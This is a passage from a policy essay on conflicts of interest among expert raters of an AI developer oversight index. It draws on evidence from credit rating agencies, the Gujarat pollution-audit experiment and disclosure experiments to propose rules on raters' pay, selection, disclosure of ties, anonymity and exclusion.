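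Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how banks got ratings for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank could use the agency's software for free, so it often knew the likely result before it applied. It then submitted the deal and discussed the assumptions with the agency's analysts. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating. The agency therefore earned its full fee only if the bank accepted its rating.

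Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using one large agency's own data. For each deal, they compared the share that the agency's model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was higher in 84 per cent of cases, and on average by 12.1 percentage points. The agency added most to deals with the smallest AAA shares under the model. In the lowest fifth, the model's AAA share was 42.6 per cent and the agency added another 26.8 points. In the highest fifth, it added almost nothing.

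The managers' experience and protections such as insurance could have justified departing from the model, but they did not explain these adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also later had more downgrades, whereas sound corrections should have made the ratings better at predicting trouble. The agency relaxed its own standard too. Before April 2007, about 91 per cent of its AAA securities met only its AA limit on expected defaults. In the published version of the study, Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded that the average AAA tranche had only the protection against losses that a BBB rating requires. This pattern is what one would expect if the agency was trying to keep its customers, though the data can't establish the analysts' motives.

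### Shopping for a rating

Issuers can obtain inflated ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate the same bond without bias, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of *σ*. If the issuer sees all three ratings and publishes only the highest, then, for normally distributed errors, the published rating will on average be

true rating + 0.85*σ*.

With two agencies, the excess is 0.56*σ*. If *σ* is one notch, an issuer choosing among three agencies gains most of a notch. If *σ* is two notches, the gain doubles, so shopping helps issuers most when honest raters disagree most.

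Becker and Milbourn discuss two economic models of this problem. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, when products are more complex, issuers shop around more for ratings and the ratings they disclose become systematically biased. In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, agencies are more inclined to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value. In both models, more competition among agencies makes the problem worse.

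There is some evidence that issuers of CDOs did shop for ratings. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They call this evidence suggestive, and such tranches may have been riskier for other reasons. Shopping is much harder with ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. The AI Safety Index has the same protection, since the Future of Life Institute grades companies that ignore its survey.

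Competition between agencies might still lead them to lower their standards. Becker and Milbourn studied the expansion of a third agency, Fitch, whose share of bond ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and where it grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in Fitch's share went with a one-notch upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after they controlled for fixed differences between firms and for firms' finances.

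The ratings also became less informative. In one of Becker and Milbourn's estimates, firms rated below BBB− were 7.7 times as likely as better-rated firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Their explanation is that an agency protects its reputation to earn future profits, and competition reduces those profits.

Later research has questioned this result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* reports that ratings from S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The effect of competition is therefore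 uncertain, and an index host shouldn't assume that a rival would make either index more accurate, particularly if developers can offer access to whichever is more lenient.

### Analysts who hope for a job

An analyst who hopes to work for a company she rates may favour it even if the agency's fee doesn't depend on her rating. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who moved to firms they had rated. They used other agencies' ratings to estimate what rating each firm would otherwise have received. Before moving, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, but there was no sign that they did so for other firms.

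*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) points partly the other way. Kempf linked the careers of 245 analysts at Moody's to 24,406 ratings of complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27 per cent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's. Kempf measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating, and checked the results against actual losses. Analysts who were more accurate by one standard deviation were 78 per cent more likely to get such a job, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

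The banks might have hired analysts who were already good. To test whether the prospect of a job improved analysts' work, Kempf looked at changes in banks' demand for staff and at departures of colleagues who had joined Moody's in the same year but rated different products. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, her accuracy improved by an estimated 38 to 44 per cent. But analysts who were generous to a bank's deals were more likely to get a job there. Analysts also became less accurate in rating their future employers during their last year at Moody's, according to ProMarket.

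The two studies are compatible, because someone can work harder on all her ratings to impress employers in general while favouring the one she hopes to join. Among Kempf's analysts, the extra effort probably outweighed the favouritism, because only a small fraction of the securities they rated came from a future employer. On an oversight panel where each rater covers three developers, a rater who hopes to join one of them has a stake in a third of her scores.

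Oversight raters may also have less reason to build a reputation for accuracy. Banks could see how an analyst's ratings had turned out, but AI developers can't check oversight scores against later defaults. Kempf cautions that the benefit depends on how visible each person's performance is. If the host keeps individual scores secret, raters can't use them to show skill and can't easily use them to win favour.

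Raters who hope to work for a company can also be biased against its rivals. ProMarket describes research by Ben Lourie which found that stock analysts who later joined a firm they had covered became more optimistic about that firm, and more pessimistic about its competitors, before the move. In an oversight index, a rater who did this would widen the gap between two developers by overrating one and underrating the other.

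### Reforms since 2008

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, so that an agency would earn something even if the issuer disliked the result. American regulators then barred agencies from rating complex products they had helped design. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made agencies disclose when analysts left for firms they had rated. Since 2013 the European Union has required issuers of one kind of complex product to change agencies every four years.

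A more radical proposal would have stopped issuers from choosing their agency. In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker under which a board would assign an agency to give each complex product its first rating. Negotiators replaced the plan with a requirement that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) study it. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and the commission held a public discussion in 2013, but it did not adopt the plan. Issuers continued to choose their agencies, although upfront payment and disclosure came into force.

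### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested central assignment for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories had to hire and pay a private firm to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit firms needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports.

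Many of the audits were worthless. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors presumably measured nothing. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93 per cent of the factories in one sample as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent just below it. When independent engineers measured the same chimneys, they found 59 per cent over the limit.

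The experiment covered 473 factories in two regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system with four changes and left the others under the usual rules.

| What changed | Usual system | Reformed system | Evidence for this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chooses | The researchers assign auditors at random | None |
| Pay | The factory pays, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees | None |
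| Re-checks | Very little checking | Independent engineers repeat a random 20 per cent of readings without warning | Tentative: auditors who had just had a re-check also reported more accurately at factories under the usual rules |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy | Reported pollution jumped when the reward began, but without a randomised comparison |

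Under the usual rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from recruiting more honest firms. It also didn't come from the firms' extra income, which would have improved their work under both systems.

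The factories also responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from accurate reports. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The four changes worked in combination, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test them separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, an audit firm would benefit from a reputation for leniency even if a central fund paid it. If nobody re-checked the readings, a factory could bribe an assigned auditor. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, an assigned auditor would still be tempted to invent results.

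Of the individual changes, the reward for accuracy has the best evidence. When the reward began, reported pollution at factories in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to other factories. This is weaker evidence than the result for the whole package because the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed over time.

An index host could copy the assignment and the fixed pay more easily than the reward for accuracy, because no one can check an answer to the shutdown question by measuring again, as an engineer can with a chimney. Paying raters for agreeing with the panel's average would encourage them to guess what the others think, and would reward any bias the panel shares. The host can still re-check ratings in other ways, but it can't expect re-checks to discipline raters as strongly as they did in Gujarat.

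### Pressure on the host

Central selection and payment give the host more power, so they work only if the host can resist pressure. The World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, collapsed because of pressure at the Bank itself. Local lawyers, accountants and other professionals supplied much of the index's information, mostly without pay, and the Bank's staff turned their answers into scores.

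In 2021, investigators from the law firm WilmerHale reported that World Bank staff had improperly changed China's data in the 2018 edition of the Doing Business index, moving the country from 85th place to 78th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The investigators attributed the changes to pressure from the offices of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Georgieva rejected the findings. The investigators also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition and mentioned the country's contracts for Bank advice as a possible motive. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

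The problem arose after the lawyers and accountants had sent in their answers, so better rules for them would not have prevented it. An index host can protect itself by fixing its formula in advance and keeping a dated copy of every rating. It can also publish the individual ratings without names, as V-Dem does, so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. A manager who wanted to raise one developer's score would then have to alter records that other people could check.

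Owners, like customers, can influence a host. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) covers 2001 to 2010, when Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of Moody's. Moody's rated bonds more favourably than S&P did when these two investors had important stakes in the issuing company, and the difference grew with the size and length of the investment. A nonprofit host has directors and donors instead of shareholders, and its register of ties should include their holdings too.

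### Rules for an oversight index

The comparison with credit ratings has limits. Developers don't usually pay the raters of an index, so those raters avoid the most direct pressure that credit analysts face. An index also covers a few companies once or twice a year, whereas rating agencies depend on a constant flow of new deals. But an index is more vulnerable in one respect, because no later defaults will expose its mistakes and damage its reputation.

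The credit rating model will apply much more directly to the outside auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, it has the same two powers that a bond issuer has over its rating agency. An index host that uses the auditor's report as evidence should ask who set the fee, whether payment depended on the findings, and how many other auditors the developer approached.

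Foundations with no holdings in developers are the simplest source of money for an index, though many funders of AI safety have links to developers' staff or their own investments in developers. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, but a voluntary fund would leave them some power over the index. If nine developers each contribute $100,000 a year, one that dislikes its score can withdraw 11 per cent of the budget. If they contribute in proportion to revenue, the largest could threaten to withdraw far more. Developers should therefore commit the money for several years before they see any scores, or pay a levy required by law. The Gujarat experiment did not test such an arrangement, because the researchers raised the money for its central fund themselves.

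**Fixed fees.** The host should set raters' pay in advance and make it the same whatever score they give. It also has to pay enough for the work. In the earlier example, 15 raters cover three developers each. If each developer takes three days' work, a rate of $800 a day comes to $7,200 per rater and $108,000 for the panel. A token payment of $500 per rater would come to about $56 a day, and raters might then rely on a company's general reputation instead of reading the evidence. Academics often do careful work for little money, as V-Dem's experts do, but a host that pays so little will find it hard to tell which raters have been careful.

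**Selection by the host.** Developers should be able to point out a rater's undeclared tie, but the host should decide whether it matters. Otherwise developers could remove their harshest critics one at a time. Developers who control access can have the same effect without a formal veto. If a developer admits only the raters it likes, those raters will have better evidence for their scores and may have more influence on the others. The host should request access for the whole panel, on the same terms at every company, and should still rate companies that refuse, as Moody's and S&P do with bonds whose issuers won't pay for a rating.

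**Term limits.** Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had stayed longer with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on these firms' bonds, apparently because they trusted the ratings less. This supports limiting how long a rater covers one developer, although the study concerns agencies, not individual analysts. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports while factories still chose their auditors, so a term limit does not replace having the host choose the raters.

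Term limits also mean that a panel loses knowledge, because a rater may need a year or two to learn how a company works. A panel of five could replace one member each year, so that everyone serves five years. If the new member scores a developer one point lower than the old one did, the panel's average falls by 0.2. If the host replaced all five at once and all the newcomers were that much harsher, the average would fall by a full point, and readers might think the company had changed.

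The host should not sell developers advice on improving their scores, and neither should its raters while they serve. A low score makes whoever advised the developer look incompetent, so a host that sells advice has a reason to score its clients well. It also risks losing a customer, as the World Bank did when it sold advice to governments it was ranking. The host can still explain its criteria and correct factual errors, provided it does so for free and publishes its answers for every developer to read.

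## Disclosure rules: what raters declare, to whom, and what it changes

An index host that pays fixed fees and chooses its own raters avoids creating new ties, but the raters still have their existing ones. Requiring raters to disclose those ties is the mildest response, and it lets the panel keep people with inside knowledge. The evidence that disclosure makes judgments more accurate is weak, though, and in some experiments disclosure made them worse.

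### What to ask

Scientific journals have long asked authors about their ties, but the period covered varies. *Nature* asks about the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). More than 5,400 medical journals use a standard form that covers the past three years. An index host could also ask raters about fees and grants from the past three years. Shares can influence a rater for as long as the rater owns them, and non-disparagement agreements for as long as they are in force, so both need a different rule.

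The host also has to set a minimum amount for reporting. If it asked only about single payments above $5,000, a rater who had received four payments of $2,000 from one developer would have nothing to declare. It should ask for the total from each developer instead, and set the minimum well below the sum at which it would act, so that it learns of small ties and can decide whether to ignore them.

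The questions should ask for facts and let the host decide what counts as a conflict. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe authors who acknowledged industry funding and declared no competing interests in the same article. They attribute this more to the habits of the field than to concealment. The European Union leaves more to the expert's judgment on its scientific panel of up to 60 people, which helps enforce its AI law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* requires members to declare any interests, including those of close family, that might compromise their independence or reasonably appear to. They must update the declaration before they join and whenever their circumstances change.

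A disclosure form for the running example, with 15 raters and nine developers, could fit on one page. Raters would answer for themselves, their partners and their close relatives, and name the developer for each tie.

| Question | Period | Smallest amount to report |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers have employed you, and in what role? | Whole career | Any |
| Which developers' shares or options do you hold or expect to receive, apart from diversified funds? | Today | $1,000 |
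| Which developers have paid you fees, grants, prizes or travel costs? | Past three years | $500 in total |
| Which developers have given you computing credits, early access to models or unpublished data? | Past three years | $500 for credits, any access |
| Does your employer get money from a developer, or from a fund that relies on a developer's staff? | Past three years | 5 per cent of its income |
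| With which developers' staff have you written papers? | Past three years | Any |
| With which developers have you discussed a job or contract? | Past year | Any |
| Do you work or speak for a group that campaigns against a developer, or have a stake in a lawsuit involving one? | Past three years | Any |
| Have you signed anything that limits what you may say about a developer, or about your ties to it? | Still in force | Any |

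Raters should have to write "none" where they have nothing to declare. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* examined two samples of published reviews and found that 28 and 30 per cent of the reviewers made no statement about conflicts, nor did any of the 31 named editors. Readers can't tell whether these people had no ties or never considered the question.

The host should ask raters about their ties again before each round of ratings and once more a year later, because a rater who joins a developer soon after scoring it may already have been in talks with it. Raters should agree to report any other changes in their ties within two weeks, and to let the host remove their scores if they leave out a tie.

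The host needs to see every answer. Fellow raters need them only if the panel discusses companies before scoring. Publishing the answers would help readers, but an insider could lose her job as a result.

### Whether people allow for a declared tie

Disclosure could improve an index in two ways. People could allow for a rater's ties when they interpret her score, or raters could drop ties they would rather not reveal.

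Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test whether people allow for advisers' conflicts of interest. They assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or guessers. An adviser examined a jar closely and suggested a value. A guesser read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote down a guess. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and so did some advisers. The other advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value. Some guessers whose adviser had this conflict were told about it in large bold type directly under the suggestion, and the others were not told.

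The table gives the averages from the dissertation in which Cain reports the experiment. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
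| Error of the guess, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. It raised their suggestions by $4, but guessers marked the advice down by only about $2.50 more, a difference that could be due to chance. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue the coins. Individual guesses became less accurate.

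In a second experiment, 261 people estimated house prices. They had better information than the guessers in the first experiment, and each kept the same adviser for four rounds. This time the guessers discounted conflicted advice significantly, but they still earned less when the adviser disclosed the conflict (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, *The Limits of Transparency*, 2011).

Loewenstein and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra exaggeration. Some advisers expect listeners to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate, although a smaller group becomes more restrained. Advisers may also feel it is fair to mislead someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came first.

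Only part of this applies when a host averages a panel's scores. Each guesser had to correct one adviser's number in her head, but readers of an index see one average per developer. The host can make the correction for them, for instance by calculating the average with and without raters who have ties. It then matters less that people are bad at adjusting for an adviser's conflict of interest.

The exaggeration matters more, because it enters the scores before the host averages them. Suppose two of a developer's five raters have ties to it and each score it half a point too high. Together they raise the average by 0.2 points. If disclosure doubled their slant, the average would be 0.4 points too high, and a host that corrected for the original slant would remove only half the error.

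Expert raters may not react to disclosure as students did in the experiments with jars of coins. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure can reduce or increase bias, depending on whether advisers think the norm is to put clients or themselves first. Raters with a professional reputation and a fixed fee might become more careful when they disclose their ties. But in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) warn that experiments with encouraging results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. It is harder to discount the ratings of someone who sincerely thinks well of her former colleagues.

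The best evidence on experts comes from *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that randomly varied which reviewers saw authors' conflict-of-interest declarations. The main analysis covered 888 manuscripts, each with reviewers in both groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 from reviewers who saw the declaration and 2.85 from those who did not, so knowing about the conflict didn't make reviewers harsher. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, which editors typically named as the smallest that would change their decision.

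Most of the reviewers remembered the declarations. They said conflicts were important and that they could correct for them, but nobody had told the reviewers how. John and colleagues suggest that editors could bring in an extra reviewer or a methods specialist when a conflict is serious. The trial does not show that the reviewers were wrong to leave their scores alone, since many of the conflicted papers may have been sound.

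Oversight raters will be in these reviewers' position whenever they read a safety test that a developer paid for. Naming the payer at the top of the file probably won't change their scores. The host should also give raters an instruction, such as to give no credit for a good test result unless the evaluator explains who chose the tests.

Disclosure can create a different problem when raters discuss a company together. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, some advisers could win a prize by persuading people to choose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people who received this bad advice, 52 per cent followed it when the adviser didn't mention the prize, and 81 per cent when the adviser disclosed it. Those told about the prize trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when an outside source told them about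 the conflict, or when they could choose in private. A host should therefore circulate the list of ties, rather than leave raters to announce their own, and collect scores privately after any discussion.

### Whether people drop ties they would have to reveal

Advisers in the coin experiment could not refuse their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) compared advisers who could refuse the conflict with advisers who could not. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. When advisers could not refuse the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse. On average, it was 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 dots too high with it.

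The researchers then let a new group of advisers choose between receiving $5 if the other person's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Without disclosure, 63 per cent chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose their choice, 33 per cent chose it, and the average advice was 8 dots too high, compared with 62 without disclosure. In a repeat with 248 university alumni, 39 per cent chose the conflict without disclosure and 16 per cent with it.

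Advisers who chose a conflict of interest did not exaggerate significantly more when they had to disclose it. Moral licensing may therefore mainly affect people who feel they had no choice. On an oversight panel, that would mean raters with ties they can't undo, such as past employment or a spouse's job.

The advisers gave up a few dollars at most, but larger sums seem harder to refuse. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research on American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In states that required public posting, payments fell among doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose among those who accepted more. After the federal law of 2012, the average payment hardly changed, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. The effect on medical decisions is hard to interpret, because a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both generic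 and branded.

Disclosure is therefore most likely to remove small ties. A professor can return $800 of computing credits, but an engineer is unlikely to sell $2 million of shares to join a panel that pays her $7,200. In the invented list of 200 candidates, 30 had only small fees or credits, and a disclosure rule might persuade them to cut those ties. This also supports a low reporting minimum, because disclosure gives raters no reason to give up a tie they don't have to declare.

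### Ties that nobody declared

A disclosure rule fails if raters leave out their ties, and researchers who study technology often do. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced today's chatbots. About 28 per cent had at least one author who listed a company as their affiliation, and in 2024 the share was over a third. The study did not count grants, shareholdings or consulting, and the field's main association does not require authors to declare them, so the full share of papers with ties is unknown but must be higher.

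Research on social media gives a better idea of how much goes undeclared. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues took 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for the authors' links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They found links recent enough to declare for 49 per cent of the articles, but only 20 per cent mentioned any link. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had one. A stricter definition would give a lower figure, since the study counted having written a paper with a company's staff, which was the most common link.

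Academic editors, who judge other researchers' work, were no more open. About a third had a link to one of the companies, and none of the published articles disclosed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. A host that searched the web for its raters' ties would probably miss most of their company funding, so it should ask for full CVs and lists of grants.

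Omissions also occur in work meant to influence AI policy. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised an article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. By their count, five of its 17 authors had company roles that it did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded technology companies, including Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, without naming the companies. A legislator reading the article might not have known about these roles, though many specialists would have. The critics also have a position on AI policy, since David Krueger founded Evitable.

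Some people can't disclose a tie because they don't know about it. In November 2024 Epoch AI presented FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not publicly acknowledge the support until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role.

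Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in January 2025 that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that his organisation should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was keeping a separate set which OpenAI had not seen. The last question on the form is for cases where a contract prevents disclosure. If a rater answers that she can't discuss her relationship with a developer, the host should treat her as tied to it.

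### Names, anonymity and an insider's job

Publishing raters' names lets outsiders spot ties the host missed, but it also lets developers identify whom to pressure. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret and will neither confirm nor deny that a particular person took part. Coppedge and colleagues explain that participation can be dangerous in repressive countries, and that nobody can predict which countries will become repressive. Governments also have reason to influence the ratings, because international bodies use them in assessments that can affect a country's standing. An AI developer that knew its raters' names could likewise offer them jobs or cut off their access to its models.

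The EU publishes its panel members' names, CVs and declarations of interest. Its members have less to fear from developers because the rules bar anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. Publishing the same details would be much riskier for a panel that includes developers' own staff.

| Panel | Names | Ties | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
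| V-Dem | Secret | Not published | Published |
| EU scientific panel | Published | Published | None, as the panel gives opinions and warnings |
| AI Safety Index | Published | A statement that reviewers have no conflicts | Secret |

Recent events at OpenAI show why an insider might hesitate. On 9 October 2026 the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI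 says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI or the three researchers are right, but either account could discourage a colleague from joining a panel. OpenAI's account implies that an employee who deals with outside assessors can lose her job over how she handles information, while the researchers' account implies that she can lose it for doing safety work the company dislikes. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

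Anonymity would protect an employee from punishment for a low score, but it would not release her from a duty of confidentiality. The host should ask her for a score and how confident she is in it, and tell her not to send internal documents. It should also offer her independent legal advice before she agrees to take part.

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the index. Advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments gave up conflicts that would otherwise have been disclosed to the people they advised, and a declaration that only the host sees may have a weaker effect. Anonymous raters can also favour a developer without embarrassment. But publishing names and ties together may be unfair to insiders who rate accurately. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, Sah and Feiler (2020) describe a "disclosure penalty", in which advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a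 conflict were trusted less than their advice deserved.

### Publishing ties without names

A host can publish raters' ties and scores while keeping their names secret. It first checks each rater's disclosure form against her CV, grant records and published papers. Then it replaces her name with a random code and publishes each score beside one of four categories: no declared tie, a tie to the developer under review, a tie to a rival, or a tie to critics or litigants.

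Asking developers to confirm payments to panel members would reveal who is on the panel, so the host could ask each developer about all 200 candidates instead. Someone outside the organisation could hold the list that links codes to names. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) also recommends involving an external third party in disclosure.

These labels would help readers more than a general warning that some raters have ties. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed conflicted advice properly only when they saw it alongside unconflicted advice, both were accurately labeled, they received both at the same time, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A published table of scores can meet all of these conditions except the last.

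Raters' identities are much harder to keep secret on a small panel. An oversight panel has 15 raters, while V-Dem has thousands. V-Dem also removes indirect clues to its experts' identities as well as their names. Suppose the host of an oversight panel publishes a score of 1 from someone who left a developer's safety team within the past two years. If eight people fit that description and only one of them has criticised the company in public, the company will suspect her, perhaps wrongly.

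Using the same code for all of a rater's scores adds another clue. There are 84 ways to choose three developers out of nine. If the host assigned them at random, the chance that none of the other 14 raters had the same three as a given rater would be about

(83/84)¹⁴ ≈ 0.85.

If all of a rater's scores are published under one code, anyone who knows which three companies she covered can usually find them. The host can prevent this by giving her a different code for each developer. Outsiders could then no longer tell whether she is harsh towards every company or only one, so the host would have to check that itself.

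Raters who interview a developer's staff can't be anonymous to that developer. The host can then hide only who gave which score, and sometimes it can't hide even that. If all five raters give the developer a 1, the developer knows how each of them scored it. If only one of the five used to work there and a single score is labeled "tie to this developer", the developer can tell that the score is hers.

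A simple safeguard is to publish a category's scores for a single developer only when at least three of the raters scoring that developer fall into the category. On a panel of five with two tied raters, the tied scores would never qualify. The host could instead pool them across all nine developers, which in this example would give 18 tied scores out of 45. A current employee may still be easy to identify if her employer knows she takes part, and the host should tell her so before she signs the form.

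## Exclusion rules: who is kept off the panel and what knowledge is lost

On a panel of 15, it is hard to publish members' ties without exposing an insider. A host could avoid this by recruiting only people with no ties, which is the aim of an exclusion rule. In practice these rules bar only some ties, and which ones they bar depends on a few words in their text.

### Three rules and what they let through

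The European Union's scientific panel on AI has the most detailed rule. Its 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. A 2025 Commission regulation bars members, during their two-year term, from working for any AI provider or having a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence.

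This ban covers many companies but few kinds of ties. A computer scientist who spends one day a week at a ten-person firm selling AI software to dentists would have to give up that job to join the panel, even if she had never dealt with a leading developer. But a former OpenAI engineer who still owned shares in the company could join. So could a professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grant, if the company's contract was with the university.

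The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) is stricter than the regulation. It required candidates to have no jobs or contracts with providers when they applied, and it omits the regulation's wording about affecting independence. Taken literally, it would rule out anyone who pays for ChatGPT, because a subscription is a contract with a provider. The regulation's wording avoids this, but officials then have to decide which contracts affect independence.

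For V-Dem, Coppedge and colleagues disqualify anyone who has or has had a close association with political parties, senior officials or politically affiliated think tanks. They also avoid people who might be beholden to powerful actors because of threats or money, and those who speak for a party or an "ideological tendency". But roughly 70 per cent of V-Dem's experts work at universities, many of which presumably get money from the state, so a public salary alone doesn't disqualify anyone.

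When impartial experts are hard to find, V-Dem looks for people who together hold a range of views. If an index host applied V-Dem's main rule to AI developers instead of governments, it would exclude most people who have worked on safety at a developer, and would often have to seek a range of views instead.

The AI Safety Index states only that its reviewers have no conflicts of interest, so readers can't tell which old jobs, grants or small shareholdings the institute counted as conflicts. The table compares the other two rules as if V-Dem's applied to AI developers.

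| Candidate | EU panel | V-Dem's rule, applied to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee of a developer | Barred | Barred |
| Consultant with a developer's contract | Barred if the contract could affect independence | Barred if the fees make her beholden |
| Former employee | Not barred, but must declare jobs from the past five years | Barred if the association was close |
| Shareholder | Not barred, but must declare large holdings | Barred if the stake makes her beholden |
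| Researcher whose university has a developer's grant | Not barred, but must declare the support | Probably allowed if the grant is small |
| Employee of an evaluator that developers pay | Not barred unless she has a contract of her own | Depends on how close the two organisations are |
| Spokesperson for a campaign against developers | Not barred, but must declare the position | Barred |

### What the EU's declaration form adds

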